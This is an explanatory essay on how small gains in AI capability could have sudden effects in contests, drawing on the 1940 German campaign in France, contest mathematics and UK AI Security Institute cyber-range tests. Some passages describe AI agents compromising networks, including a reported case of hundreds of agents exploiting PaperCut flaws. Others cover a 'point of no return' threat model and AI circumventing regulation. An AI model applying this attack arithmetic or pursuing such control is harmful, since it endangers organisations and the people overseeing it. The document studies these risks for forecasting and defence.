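# Where Small Gains from AI Could Have Sudden Effects: Cyber Operations, Trading, AI Research and Other Contests

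## The claim and the battles behind it

An abrupt effect of artificial intelligence (AI) is a large, rapid change in outcomes that follows from a small or gradual change in what AI systems can do. Most of AI's effects on the economy are gradual. One firm adopts a tool and its staff draft reports somewhat faster, and another firm does the same a year later. In a battle, however, a modest advantage can decide the outcome within days if the side that holds it has organised itself to use it. Some civilian activities may be more like battles than office work in this respect, including breaking into computer networks, codebreaking, automated trading, AI research and elections. If so, AI models that already exist could suddenly change outcomes in these activities.

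The change would be in integration, which means joining an existing model to tools, data, other agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) and working procedures so that it does a whole job. A model that can spot a flaw in a program when someone pastes in the code can help a programmer. If the same model has access to a network, a record of what it has already tried and a second model to check its results, it may manage a break-in from start to finish. Between these two setups there is a threshold, the level of capability at which an outcome changes from one state to another, in this case from secure to breached. Progress that stops short of the threshold may have almost no visible effect.

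### France in 1940

The German defeat of France shows the pattern in war. Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940 with 135 divisions against 151 Allied ones, according to the economic historian Adam Tooze. It had about 2,400 tanks, while the French army alone had between 3,400 and 4,100, and the Allies had nearly twice as many guns. Many German tanks were weakly armed. The Panzer I had two machine guns and the Panzer II a 20-millimetre gun, and they faced Allied tanks with guns of 37 millimetres or more. Germany had a clear numerical lead only in the air, with some 5,600 aircraft to fewer than 3,000. Yet the French army was close to collapse by 16 May, and the fighting ended on 25 June, a little over six weeks after it began.

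The Germans won in large part because of where they put their forces. They sent 29 divisions into Belgium and the Netherlands as a diversion, and 57 Allied divisions, including the best French and British ones, went to meet them. Another 19 mediocre German divisions faced 36 French divisions along the fortified Maginot Line. That left 45 of the best German divisions for the Ardennes, a hilly forest that French commanders thought unsuitable for tanks and that only 18 second-rate Belgian and French divisions defended. The German army was slightly smaller overall, but it outnumbered the defenders there by five to two.

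The armoured units were also more than collections of tanks. Citino (2011), in *The War Hitler Won*, describes the panzer division as a formation built around tanks, with its own infantry, artillery, reconnaissance, supply columns and bridging equipment, all able to keep up with the tanks. Other armies had all of these components, but the Germans had combined them so that one formation could break a defensive line, drive through the gap, pursue, and then regroup and do it again.

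Command also mattered. Karl-Heinz Frieser's *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, the best-known study of the campaign, attributes the outcome to how each side carried out its plans, including improvised ones. HistoryNet's review of the book, also titled *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, reports that the German army had at least 12 times as many trained radio operators as the French. German units typically acted on an order within minutes, while the French rarely took less than two or three days to act. When General Maxime Weygand took over the French army in mid-campaign, his new headquarters had one telephone, and its operator was at lunch from noon until two. German commanders also traditionally set the mission and left the method to whoever was on the spot.

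All of this came together at Sedan, on the river Meuse. An armoured group with 1,222 tanks crossed the Ardennes on four roads, in columns each about 400 kilometres long. Petrol lorries in the columns refuelled the vehicles at every stop, and drivers took stimulants to keep going for three days and nights. The group had to reach the river by the evening of 13 May, before the French could react. If Allied bombers had got through the German fighters, the packed roads could have become a disaster.

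German aircraft bombed the French positions at Sedan on 13 May. The bombing destroyed little (the French Second Army reported two tanks lost to aircraft), but it wore down the men of the French 55th Division. German infantry, with artillery and tanks firing directly at the bunkers, did the hard fighting. That evening a French artillery battery reported German tanks in a village behind the front. The report was false, but many French soldiers ran, according to the ww2history.com article *WW2 Relevance*. By the next day the division had disintegrated. Heinz Guderian, the armoured corps commander there, broke out westward against instructions, and within a week German tanks had reached the Channel and trapped the Allied armies in Belgium. Hundreds of thousands of men escaped by sea from Dunkirk, but according to Citino the Germans took about two million prisoners in the campaign.

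### Design or luck

Frieser (2022), in *Blitzkrieg-Legende*, the fifth German edition of the same study, rejects the popular account of the campaign as the first full use of blitzkrieg, a doctrine of "lightning war" that the German army had worked out beforehand. He argues that Germany's leaders expected years of fighting, as in the First World War, and had planned their economy and army for that. On the eve of the attack, many German generals feared a disaster, and the British and French commanders had good reason for confidence. The HistoryNet reviewer, summarising the book, calls the plan foolhardy and thinks a merely decent Allied performance should have stopped it. Tooze likewise describes a lucky gamble, with no armoured division in reserve had it failed. Venable (2020), in *Paralysis in Peer Conflict*, cites the historian Ernest May, who attributes the defeat less to German brilliance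 than to the Allies' failure to imagine an attack through the Ardennes.

Other writers think this goes too far. Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940 accident or design* argues against Frieser's thesis, mainly on the grounds that a long run of accidents is unlikely to favour one side every time. German tanks had radios because Guderian had ordered them, and he had set out the case for massed armour, surprise and speed in a 1937 book, three years before Sedan. Even the disobedience was in a sense deliberate, since the army had trained its officers to seize openings without waiting for permission. Citino takes a middle position. He argues that the Germans did not invent blitzkrieg and hardly used the word, but had a habit of fighting short wars of movement that went back to seventeenth-century Prussia, a poor state that could not win long wars. Tanks and aircraft fitted into that habit.

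The war games that German intelligence officers ran before the attack are also evidence that the German success was not pure luck. The officers who played the Allies used French and British methods, which did not plan for surprise, and the results helped persuade the chief of the army general staff, Franz Halder, that the Ardennes plan could work. So the Germans had at least an estimate of how slowly their opponents would respond.

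The two readings can be reconciled. Radios, combined divisions and delegated command brought the German army close to a threshold, and chance then played a large part in whether it crossed. Several times the Germans forestalled an Allied counter-move by only a few hours. This makes 1940 hard to use as a guide. A forecaster in April who counted tanks would have got the outcome wrong, and even one who knew all about the radios would have been guessing. The campaign is also famous because the gamble succeeded. German losses were heavy, and by the end of May the air force had lost 30 percent of its aircraft. Venable argues more generally that the campaigns soldiers admire for paralysing an enemy usually also depended on destroying many men and machines.

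### How opponents caught up

The window is the time between when one side gains an advantage and when its opponents match or block it. In 1940 the window was short but long enough for Germany. By June, in the second phase of the campaign, French units had begun to adapt to German methods, but the Allies had already lost their best armies.

Citino's survey of the early war shows how much depended on surviving the first meeting with the German army. The Polish, Danish, Norwegian, French, Yugoslav and Greek armies did not survive it. Britain lost its first four encounters but could retreat behind the Channel. The Soviet army suffered about four million casualties in 1941, some three million of them prisoners, but the Soviet Union was still fighting when the Germans were outside Moscow in December. As Citino puts it, the question each time was whether Germany's opponents could learn to read its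 methods before it was too late, and those that had space, water or time did.

By 1943 massed armour and air support no longer brought quick decisions. Tanks and aircraft have their greatest shock effect when they are new, and Venable notes that an enemy can develop countermeasures against them. In late 1943 the Allied advance in Italy stopped at the Gustav Line, a German defensive network south of Rome. Several offensives failed to break the line, and two months of air attacks on supply routes in the spring of 1944 did not make the defenders collapse. The breakthrough that May required better weather, massive reinforcements and closer coordination between infantry and artillery. The Allies had far more equipment than Guderian, but they took months to cover a distance that his divisions would have covered in days.

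The larger war also turned against Germany. France's defeat ended the Third Republic but not the opposing coalition. On 16 May 1940, the day after the breakthrough on the Meuse, President Roosevelt asked the United States Congress for the capacity to build 50,000 aircraft a year.

### Five features of a battle

Five features of the 1940 campaign help explain why a modest advantage had such a large and sudden effect. AI could also have abrupt effects on activities that share these features.

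- The outcome is discrete. It has only a few possible states, such as won or lost, with little in between. The line at Sedan either held or broke.
- There is an active opponent, someone working for the opposite result. Soil does not adapt to a better plough, but an army does adapt to better tanks. Only the margin over the opponent counts.
- The winner takes most of the prize. In the extreme case, a winner-take-all contest, the side slightly ahead gets all or nearly all of it. Germany did not gain territory in proportion to its advantage in radios; it gained control of France.
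- Many outcomes flip together. The break at one river crossing made the Allied positions throughout Belgium untenable, so armies that nobody had beaten in the field were lost as well.
- One side moves first and picks the time and place. On the morning of 13 May French intelligence still thought the main German effort was in central Belgium.

None of these guarantees an abrupt effect. A small lead can be decisive because there is an opponent to beat, but that opponent may also catch up. The mathematics of contests addresses how much a small lead changes the chance of winning.

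### Could the decisive moment come before faster growth?

If AI can have abrupt effects in battle-like activities, then economic statistics may give little warning of them. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, made a version of this argument about the most extreme case. Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, was writing against the habit of measuring AI's advance by growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. What matters more, in this view, is the "point of no return", the day on which people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. (It would more likely be a stretch of time than a day.)

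Faster growth and a point of no return would both be effects of AI's abilities. Growth speeds up once AI has acquired one set of abilities and firms have had time to put them to use. A point of no return arrives once AI has acquired some set of abilities, perhaps a different one, and someone has had time to use those. The two dates will coincide only if the two sets of abilities are closely related and take a similar amount of time to put to use. Kokotajlo sees no strong reason to assume either.

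In several scenarios, the point of no return comes before AI has large economic effects. The skills needed to win in politics or war might be easier to develop than those needed to run a whole economy. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction could find it worth the price. Conquest can also be faster than raising world output, which takes years of designing products, building factories and displacing established firms. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Rival governments could keep their best AI off the market. AI persuasion could damage public debate before AI did much to raise output. A later version of the essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, adds a suggestion from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that regulation might hold back AI's economic effects until AI was powerful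 enough to get around it.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects the opposite order. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with the roughly 3 percent that Kokotajlo takes as normal. Christiano reasons that before anyone builds a powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse version that is already very valuable. He imagines AI that raises growth to about 50 percent a year, followed some years later by AI that does much more. He also thinks output is a good indicator of AI's other large effects, including military advantage. If he is right, nobody would lose a decisive contest to AI while the economy still looked ordinary.

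Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, dominated the oceans, and held ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. World output was still following roughly the same trend as it had since antiquity. The usual date for the start of the Industrial Revolution is 1760, and growth picked up strongly only around 1850. If there was a point after which Europe's dominance was very hard to prevent, it came before growth accelerated.

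Kokotajlo advises against relying heavily on this comparison, since other episodes might fit AI as well or better, and it is not clear what would correspond to AI systems failing to do what their makers want. World growth also sped up only once on this scale, after millennia of slow change, so almost any large political event in recorded history came "before growth accelerated", including many that had nothing to do with technology. The conquests show that domination does not need industrial growth, but they are much weaker evidence about whether domination or faster growth comes first when a single technology drives both. They also took about two centuries, which is fast only compared with the pace of economic change at the time.

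According to Kokotajlo's later account, Christiano was unconvinced when the two discussed the essay. He argued that companies will be able to develop and deploy AI products much faster than earlier kinds of product, so the economic effects need not lag far behind the abilities. The disagreement depends mainly on how fast useful AI spreads through the economy. If it spreads within months, economic effects can serve as a barometer of AI's abilities, but if it takes a decade, a contest could be over before those effects appear.

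The Second World War gives some support to each of them. The Allies had greater output and resources, and economic size was a fair predictor of the outcome of the five-year war. It was a poor predictor of the six-week campaign in France, which mattered more to the people living there.

Kokotajlo also answers the objection that AI has many more ways to be useful than to cause a point of no return, so some extra growth should come first. He replies that faster growth might require automating, say, 30 percent of the tasks people do, and that it would not be surprising if those tasks included enough to make at least one route to a point of no return possible. The 30 percent figure is an illustration, and his reply shows only that the order is uncertain, which is all he claims in the essay.

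### Why business adoption makes a smooth curve

Most businesses adopt AI under conditions quite unlike those at Sedan. An accounting firm that automates its invoices benefits whether or not a rival is working against it, and the benefit is proportional to the hours saved. Automating invoices at one firm also does not cause them to be automated at another.

Individual tasks can still have thresholds. A program that reads invoices may be useless until its error rate falls below what an auditor will accept, and worth using as soon as it does. Total output grows smoothly when many tasks reach their thresholds at different times. Suppose an economy consists of 1,000 tasks of equal size, and AI raises the output of each by 20 percent once it is good enough for that task. Each switch then adds 0.02 percent to total output. If the switches are spread evenly over ten years, AI adds about 2 percent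 a year to output, a steady rise even though each task changes overnight. If all 1,000 tasks switched in the same week, output would jump by 20 percent.

There are good reasons to expect the timing to be spread out. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts examined arguments that progress would jump around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. It points out that there is unlikely to be a single threshold for competing with even one particular worker, because a job contains many tasks and the machine's advantage differs from one to the next. People can also use a machine for the tasks it does well and do the rest themselves. And a new product usually replaces something only slightly worse. Someone with a decent audio player is in no hurry to get a better one, so adoption is gradual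 even when copying the software costs nothing.

Firms also have to reorganize. *The Economics of Growth*, by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, reviews research on technologies such as the steam engine and the electric dynamo, which raised output in the long run but required costly restructuring that could even reduce output at first. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a job that do not speed up limit the speed of the whole. If AI does 30 percent of a job ten times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job goes only about 37 percent faster. The LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* uses this rule to argue that even gradual progress in AI might have no major effect on GDP until AI was close to transforming the economy. The GDP curve would then be smooth but also flat for a long time, which would make it an even worse early warning.

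AI Impacts also objects that where a threshold is known and the prize is large, competition should use up most of the sudden gain in advance, in battle as much as in business. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would know this and would work towards that speed until a gun that reached it cost nearly a hundred times as much to make. Bullet speed might then jump without a jump in value for money. The group offers this as theory, partly supported by the example of nuclear weapons, which were a leap in explosive power per kilogram but not obviously in cost-effectiveness.

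The argument depends on people seeing the threshold coming. French commanders in 1940 did not. They planned to spread their tanks out in small groups and assumed an enemy would do much the same, so they did not prepare to stop a massed attack through the Ardennes. France had built more than 3,000 tanks and could have afforded radios and trained operators. Integrating existing AI models could leave the same kind of gap, because it may cost little compared with the models themselves and a defender who watches only for better models could miss it.

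## How a small gain in capability can decide an outcome

A gap that would cost little to close, like the French army's shortage of radios, matters a great deal only if the outcome is very sensitive to small differences. Four mechanisms can make it that sensitive: attrition between two forces, contests for a single prize, long chains of steps that must all succeed, and processes in which each event triggers more events. Each has a simple formula.

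### Attrition

During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote equations for two forces that fire at each other. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives the main result in a few lines. Let A and B be the numbers of units on each side. Each unit of the first force puts *a* enemy units out of action per day, and each unit of the second puts out *b*. The losses are then

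dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Dividing one equation by the other removes time and leaves aA dA = bB dB. Integrating both sides gives

aA² − bB² = constant

for as long as the battle lasts. This is Lanchester's square law. A force's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, and the side that starts out stronger wins, because the constant cannot change sign.

Suppose both forces have 1,000 units and the first has 20 percent more effective fire, so that a = 1.2 and b = 1. The constant, aA² − bB², is then 200,000. When the second force has no units left, 1.2A² = 200,000, so the first still has about 408. If the forces fought in one-to-one duels, strength would be proportional to numbers (Lanchester's linear law), and the winner would keep only about 167. Under the square law, even a force with a 1 percent edge wins, with about 100 survivors.

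The lead grows during the battle because each unit the weaker side loses stops firing. In the example, the stronger force loses 388 units while destroying the first 500 opponents, but only 204 while destroying the remaining 500.

Numbers count for more than quality, so a force does better by fighting the enemy in pieces. MacKay imagines a force three times as effective as its enemy but half as numerous. It loses if it meets the whole enemy at once, but if it can fight one half at a time, it wins with nearly 60 percent of its units left. Germany's concentration in the Ardennes in 1940 followed the same principle.

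The law holds only if all units on both sides are in action, aim their fire, know when they have hit a target and quickly find another, according to *Targeting, Deployment, and Loss-Tolerance in Lanchester Engagements* (Atkinson, Kress and MacKay, 2021). Real forces often fail to meet one of these conditions. In the paper's model, a force that knows how many enemies it started with, but cannot tell which it has already destroyed, needs twice its opponent's effectiveness to break even. The side with 20 percent better fire would lose if it had this problem. If that force can also deploy only a third of its units at once, and withdraws after losing three quarters of them, it needs about four times the effectiveness or twice the numbers. At Ein-A-Tinna in 1982, six Syrian tanks prevailed over 30 Israeli ones because the terrain forced the Israelis into a single column, so that only one could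 fight at a time.

Real battles fit the square law badly. An early study of the American landing on Iwo Jima found a reasonable match between computed and actual American casualties, but none of the nine later tests on historical data listed in the Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* could establish the law. Five of the nine use the battle of Kursk in 1943, so the tests are not fully independent. One of the nine, *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004), found that the square law, the linear law and a logarithmic version all fitted about equally, and none of them well. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (Fricker, 1998) rejected the square and linear laws for the German offensive of 1944. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) found that the square law predicted the Soviet figures at Kursk worse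 than a simple average did.

Win rates also depend much less on troop numbers than the law implies. In a count of 564 engagements fought between 1600 and 1973, included in the Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester Equations*, attackers with at least as many troops as the defender won 68 percent of the time, and outnumbered attackers won 57 percent. This may be partly because outnumbered commanders tend to attack only when they have some other advantage. The same collection reprints the physicist Janice Fain's study of 60 engagements in Italy in 1943 and 1944, which concluded that tactics were important in determining the results.

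MacKay expects the poor fit because Lanchester's equations describe constant slaughter without tactics, and nobody keeps accurate daily records in such conditions. Lanchester meant the equations for air combat, not long land campaigns, and also applied them to Nelson's tactics at Trafalgar.

The numbers are therefore a poor guide to any particular battle, but the mechanism applies more generally. A lead grows wherever winning one exchange removes some of the opponent's means of winning the next. For example, a trading firm that loses money has less capital for its next trade. Burglary doesn't work this way, because breaking into one office does not weaken the locks on any other.

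### Contests

In most contests the better side sometimes loses. Economists describe this with a contest success function, which turns each side's effort or capability into its chance of winning. In the most common version, which the economist Gordon Tullock used to study lobbying, a side with capability x facing an opponent with capability y wins with probability

p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

The exponent m, the steepness of the contest, determines how strongly the chance of winning responds to a small advantage. With a 20 percent edge (x = 1.2, y = 1), a side wins 55 percent of the time at m = 1 and 86 percent at m = 10.

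| Edge over the opponent | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 10 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 51% | 54% | 62% | 99% |
| 20 percent | 55% | 63% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 50 percent | 60% | 77% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The steepness depends on how much luck affects the outcome. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013) explain in *Contest functions* that the formula follows if each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random factor of a certain kind. When luck dominates, m is close to zero and the contest is a lottery, but m grows without limit as luck disappears, until the better side always wins. Hirshleifer (1989) points out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that Lanchester's battle is this second extreme, since the chance of winning jumps from zero to one at the point where the forces are equal.

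Repetition also reduces the effect of luck. A side with a 55 percent chance of winning each round has about an 84 percent chance of winning most of 101 independent rounds, and over 99 percent for 1,001 rounds. A small gain in capability can therefore sharply raise the chance of winning a contest, even if each exchange is close to a coin toss.

Hirshleifer allows p to be read as either a side's chance of winning the whole prize or the share of the prize it receives. If two firms divide a market by the formula with m = 1, a firm whose product is 20 percent better gets 55 percent of sales, which is a mild effect. In a winner-take-all contest, the same advantage gives it a 55 percent chance of winning everything.

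Hirshleifer's main point is that the outcome may depend on the difference between the two sides instead of their ratio. His alternative is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

where k plays the part of m. Under the ratio formula, 1,200 against 1,000 gives the same odds as 120 against 100, which at m = 10 means an 86 percent chance. Under the difference formula with k = 0.04, the side with 120 wins 69 percent of the time, while the side with 1,200 is almost certain to win. On the other hand, 1,020 against 1,000 is as good as 120 against 100, although the edge is only 2 percent. If differences are what count, a constant percentage lead becomes more decisive as both sides grow.

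It is not obvious which formula is right. The difference formula gives 1,001 fighters against 1,000 the same odds as two against one, while the ratio formula gives those odds to 2,000 against 1,000. Neither result seems quite believable. Hwang (2009), who raises both examples in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, builds a more general formula that has the two as limiting cases. Hirshleifer thinks the ratio formula suits an open battlefield with full information, and the difference formula suits conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired winners. Under Hirshleifer's difference formula, a side that makes no effort still has some chance of winning, whereas under Tullock's ratio formula it loses everything to an opponent who makes any effort.

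The difference formula can also make one side suddenly give up. Suppose the first side values the prize at 400 and the second at 100. In Hirshleifer's model, the second side raises its effort as the first does, but only up to a point. If the first side goes even slightly past that point, the second side's best choice drops straight to zero. With k = 0.04, the first side spends about 66 and wins 93 percent of the time against an opponent that spends nothing.

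*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies such a formula to two countries racing towards superintelligence. The outcome depends on the leader's advantage and on technological uncertainty. When there is almost no uncertainty, even the smallest lead guarantees victory, but the leader's chance of winning falls as uncertainty grows. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much uncertainty the modeller assumes.

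Data are unlikely to settle soon how steep a particular contest is. Jia and colleagues explain that researchers rarely observe effort directly and have to use stand-ins such as troop numbers. The main formulas also fit the same data so similarly that telling two of them apart would take an unrealistic amount of data, according to a survey they cite. So a claim that a contest is steep usually rests on an argument about how much luck it involves.

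### Chains of steps

Some tasks succeed only if many steps in a row go right. Breaking into a company network may take dozens. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. When each step is 90 percent reliable, a 32-step task succeeds 3 percent of the time. That rises to 19 percent when each step is 95 percent reliable, 72 percent at 99 percent reliability, and 97 percent at 99.9 percent. As reliability improves, someone who measured only completed tasks would see almost no progress for a long time and then a great deal.

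The more steps a task has, the more a small improvement in every step raises the chance of completing it. If each step becomes 1 percent more likely to succeed, a 32-step task becomes more than a third more likely to succeed.

Retries can raise an agent's chance of success without any improvement in the AI model. An agent with a 19 percent success rate has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Retrying single steps is more efficient. If the agent notices every failed step and gets one more try at it, its reliability per step rises from 95 to 99.75 percent, and it completes all 32 steps 92 percent of the time.

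Checking is never perfect, however. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the reliability of a step after an imperfect check:

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cd

Here c is the share of errors that the checker catches, and d is the share of caught errors that it repairs. The checker also flags a share f of correct steps and breaks a share b of these by "correcting" them. Suppose p is 95 percent, c and d are both 80 percent, f is 5 percent and b is 20 percent. Reliability per step rises to about 97 percent, and success on the 32-step task rises from 19 to 41 percent. If the checker instead flags 20 percent of correct steps, it breaks more steps than it repairs, and success falls to 16 percent. The paper hypothesizes that checking helps most on long chains, but its data do not cleanly test this.

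Voting can achieve much more when a task splits into small steps whose answers can be compared. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that asks a language model for the same step repeatedly and accepts an answer once that answer leads by a set number of votes. The system completed a million-step task without a mistake. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so long tasks need only slightly more computation per step than short ones.

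If a model chooses between one right and one wrong answer at each step and is right 95 percent of the time, repeating the step until one answer leads by three votes reduces the error rate to about one in 6,900. This takes an average of 3.3 votes per step and raises the success rate on a 32-step task from 19 to 99.5 percent. The calculation is Tullock's formula with 0.95 against 0.05 and m = 3, so requiring a larger lead makes success depend more steeply on the model's accuracy. Voting works only if the model's mistakes are independent, because a mistake the model makes every time will win the vote.

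The weakest assumption in this arithmetic is that errors are independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, calls this a useful starting assumption but not a confirmed law, and describes a pattern in which runs either go well or derail completely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that errors become more likely after an earlier error, and *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell during a run. If p comes from short tests, both effects make success on a long task less likely than pⁿ.

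Correlation between errors can make long tasks more reliable, although *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that it makes them exponentially less reliable. Suppose an agent fails at every step in 5 percent of runs and makes no mistakes in the other 95 percent. The average step is still 95 percent reliable, but 95 percent of runs succeed on a 32-step task, compared with 19 percent if errors were independent. Clustered errors make an agent less reliable when it could have recovered from one mistake but not from several in a row.

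They also make retries less useful, since an agent that cannot do a task will fail however many times it tries. Some evidence on this comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures an agent's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the horizon for 80 percent success was four to six times shorter. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. That would make the 80 percent horizon only about three times shorter, and Ord later concluded that the chance of failure falls as a task goes on.

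Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curve cannot show this, because the same curve can arise if some tasks are harder than others and the chance of failure within each task is constant or rising. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. In an analysis of METR's data that Zhao cites, 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, where independent runs would have given about 60 percent. Retrying a whole task therefore helps less than the ten-attempt calculation suggests.

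Retries can also do damage. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, agents that resume after a crash repeat actions they have already taken, including payments, and tests have found duplicated effects in at least half of naive retries. In a contest, a failed attempt may also warn the opponent.

### Processes that feed themselves

A bank run, a computer worm and an epidemic all consist of events that cause more events of the same kind. Let R be the average number of further events that each one directly triggers. One initial event then leads to R more, those lead to R², and so on. As long as R is below 1, the average size of the whole cascade is

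1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

A rise in R from 0.1 to 0.18 would hardly be noticeable, since the average cascade would grow from 1.1 events to 1.2. The same increase from 0.9 to 0.98 makes the average cascade five times as large, from 10 events to 50. The sum has no limit once R reaches 1, the critical value above which the process grows instead of dying out.

Real cascades stop when they run out of targets. In a standard epidemic model with 10,000 targets that infect each other at random, an outbreak that takes off reaches about 1,800 of them at R = 1.1 and 5,800 at R = 1.5. Cascade sizes also vary widely around the average. At R = 0.9, about 40 percent of initial events trigger nothing at all, and a few long cascades account for most of the total. An observer who sees many small outbreaks die out may therefore have little idea how close R is to its critical value of 1.

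*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models a software flaw whose attackers attract other attackers, while defenders try to discover the flaw and then put it in a queue for repair. The expected number of attacks is finite only if the growth rate of attackers is lower than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and the effective rate at which they patch them. Suppose defenders take five days on average to discover a flaw and another five to patch it, including time in the queue. Compared with growth of 10 percent a day in the number of attackers, the model's formula then gives 15 times as many expected attacks at 18 percent and 55 times as many at 19 percent. At 20 percent, the expected number becomes infinite. Most flaws would still attract few attacks, but the rare ones that stay open for very long raise the average.

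The critical value in this model depends on the assumption that attackers keep attracting others for as long as a flaw stays open. The researchers also analyse a version in which interest in each flaw fades over time, so the expected number of attacks stays finite however slow the defenders are, although it can be very large. Because the model places two conditions on the defenders, they also gain little by improving only the faster of their two steps.

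Automated trading can set off similar cascades when sales lower prices and trigger more sales. AI systems that speed up AI research might also create a feedback loop, and there too the outcome would depend on whether a measure of feedback is above or below a critical value.

### Thresholds crossed together

Even if a small gain in capability sharply changes the outcome of one contest or task, the effect on society is abrupt only if many such outcomes change at about the same time.

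Suppose an attacker can break into any of 10,000 companies once the attacker's capability passes that company's threshold. The thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 100 points, and about two-thirds of them are within 20 points of the average. When the attacker improves from 100 to 101, about 200 more companies become vulnerable. If two-thirds of the thresholds are instead within one point of the average, the same improvement exposes about 3,400 more. If all 10,000 companies depend on one program with the same flaw, they share a single threshold, and all of them become vulnerable as soon as the attacker passes it.

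METR's repeated runs suggest that agents mostly either can or cannot do a given task. If so, each task has something close to a threshold, and the average success rate changes gradually because those thresholds differ. A smooth average trend is therefore weak evidence that nothing will change suddenly, since it doesn't show whether the tasks that matter most have similar thresholds.

Thresholds can coincide because targets share a supplier, a piece of software or a procedure, or because attackers improve together. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, gives everyone who wants it the same new ability on the day of its release, as does a published method for joining existing models into a working system. Outcomes may also depend on each other. The break at Sedan, for example, made it impossible to hold positions that nobody had attacked.

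Cosandal and colleagues cite a 2026 case that combined a shared weakness with rapid integration. An attacker used hundreds of AI agents to develop, test and carry out attacks on recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program. The attacker was running code on a victim's machine in under four hours and went on to compromise at least 440 installations in 48 countries. That is a step, though a small one compared with the whole economy. Its size depended on how many organisations had left PaperCut exposed to the internet.

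### A lead that lasts long enough

One side must also get its advantage first and keep it long enough to use it. If both sides improve by 20 percent on the same day, Tullock's formula gives the same odds as before, but under Hirshleifer's formula the odds shift toward the side that was ahead, because the difference between the two has grown. Cosandal and colleagues give an example in which the same AI improvement for attackers and defenders makes the expected number of attacks infinite, because defenders don't keep up in finding flaws, even though they do in patching them.

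How much an attacker gains from a temporary advantage depends on how much they can do before it ends. Suppose 10,000 companies share a flaw that takes a week to fix everywhere. An attacker who can break into 100 companies a day reaches 700 of them. An attacker who runs many agents in parallel and breaks into 5,000 a day reaches all of them in two days, even if each break-in is no more sophisticated. The threshold here is the speed needed to finish before the flaw is fixed, and integration can raise an attacker's speed without a new model.

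When many companies share a weakness, one correction to the program can often protect every company that installs it. Using the weakness widely also draws attention to it. An attacker who goes slowly may stay unnoticed for longer, but the damage then builds up gradually and defenders have more chances to respond. A side can cause the most abrupt effects if it can prepare in private and act on most of its targets before the first victims have understood and reported what happened. Against the attacker who reaches 5,000 companies a day, defenders who respond everywhere within one day save half the companies, while defenders who take two days save none.

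## Cyber operations against test networks

Breaking into a company's computer network takes many steps, and at the end the attacker either controls the network or does not. Modest gains in AI could therefore have abrupt effects. Researchers look for such effects in simulated company networks, called test networks or cyber ranges. They connect an AI agent to the network, give it an objective and see how far it gets without human help.

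Much of the public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models before and after their release. AISI sets models short puzzles known as capture-the-flag tasks, in which they must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But each puzzle tests only one skill, while an attack on a real network requires a sequence of dozens of steps across many machines. Test networks measure whether a model can carry out the whole sequence.

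An intruder who controls a network's main administrator accounts can read, change or lock almost everything on it, while one who stops a few steps short may control only some ordinary machines. The outcome is not entirely all-or-nothing, because an intruder can steal valuable files without taking over the network. For its earlier test networks, AISI reported the average number of steps a model completed and the number of runs that ended in a takeover. These two measures can give very different impressions of the same model.

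### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. It has 32 steps, from the first look around to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The designers planted a route for the attacker to find, and the attacker starts with access to the network. In the April 2026 tests the strongest models had ten runs each, with a budget of 100 million tokens per run. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.)

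Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and did so in three of its ten runs. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. An increase of a little under 40 percent in average steps thus came with a rise in full takeovers from none in ten runs to three in ten.

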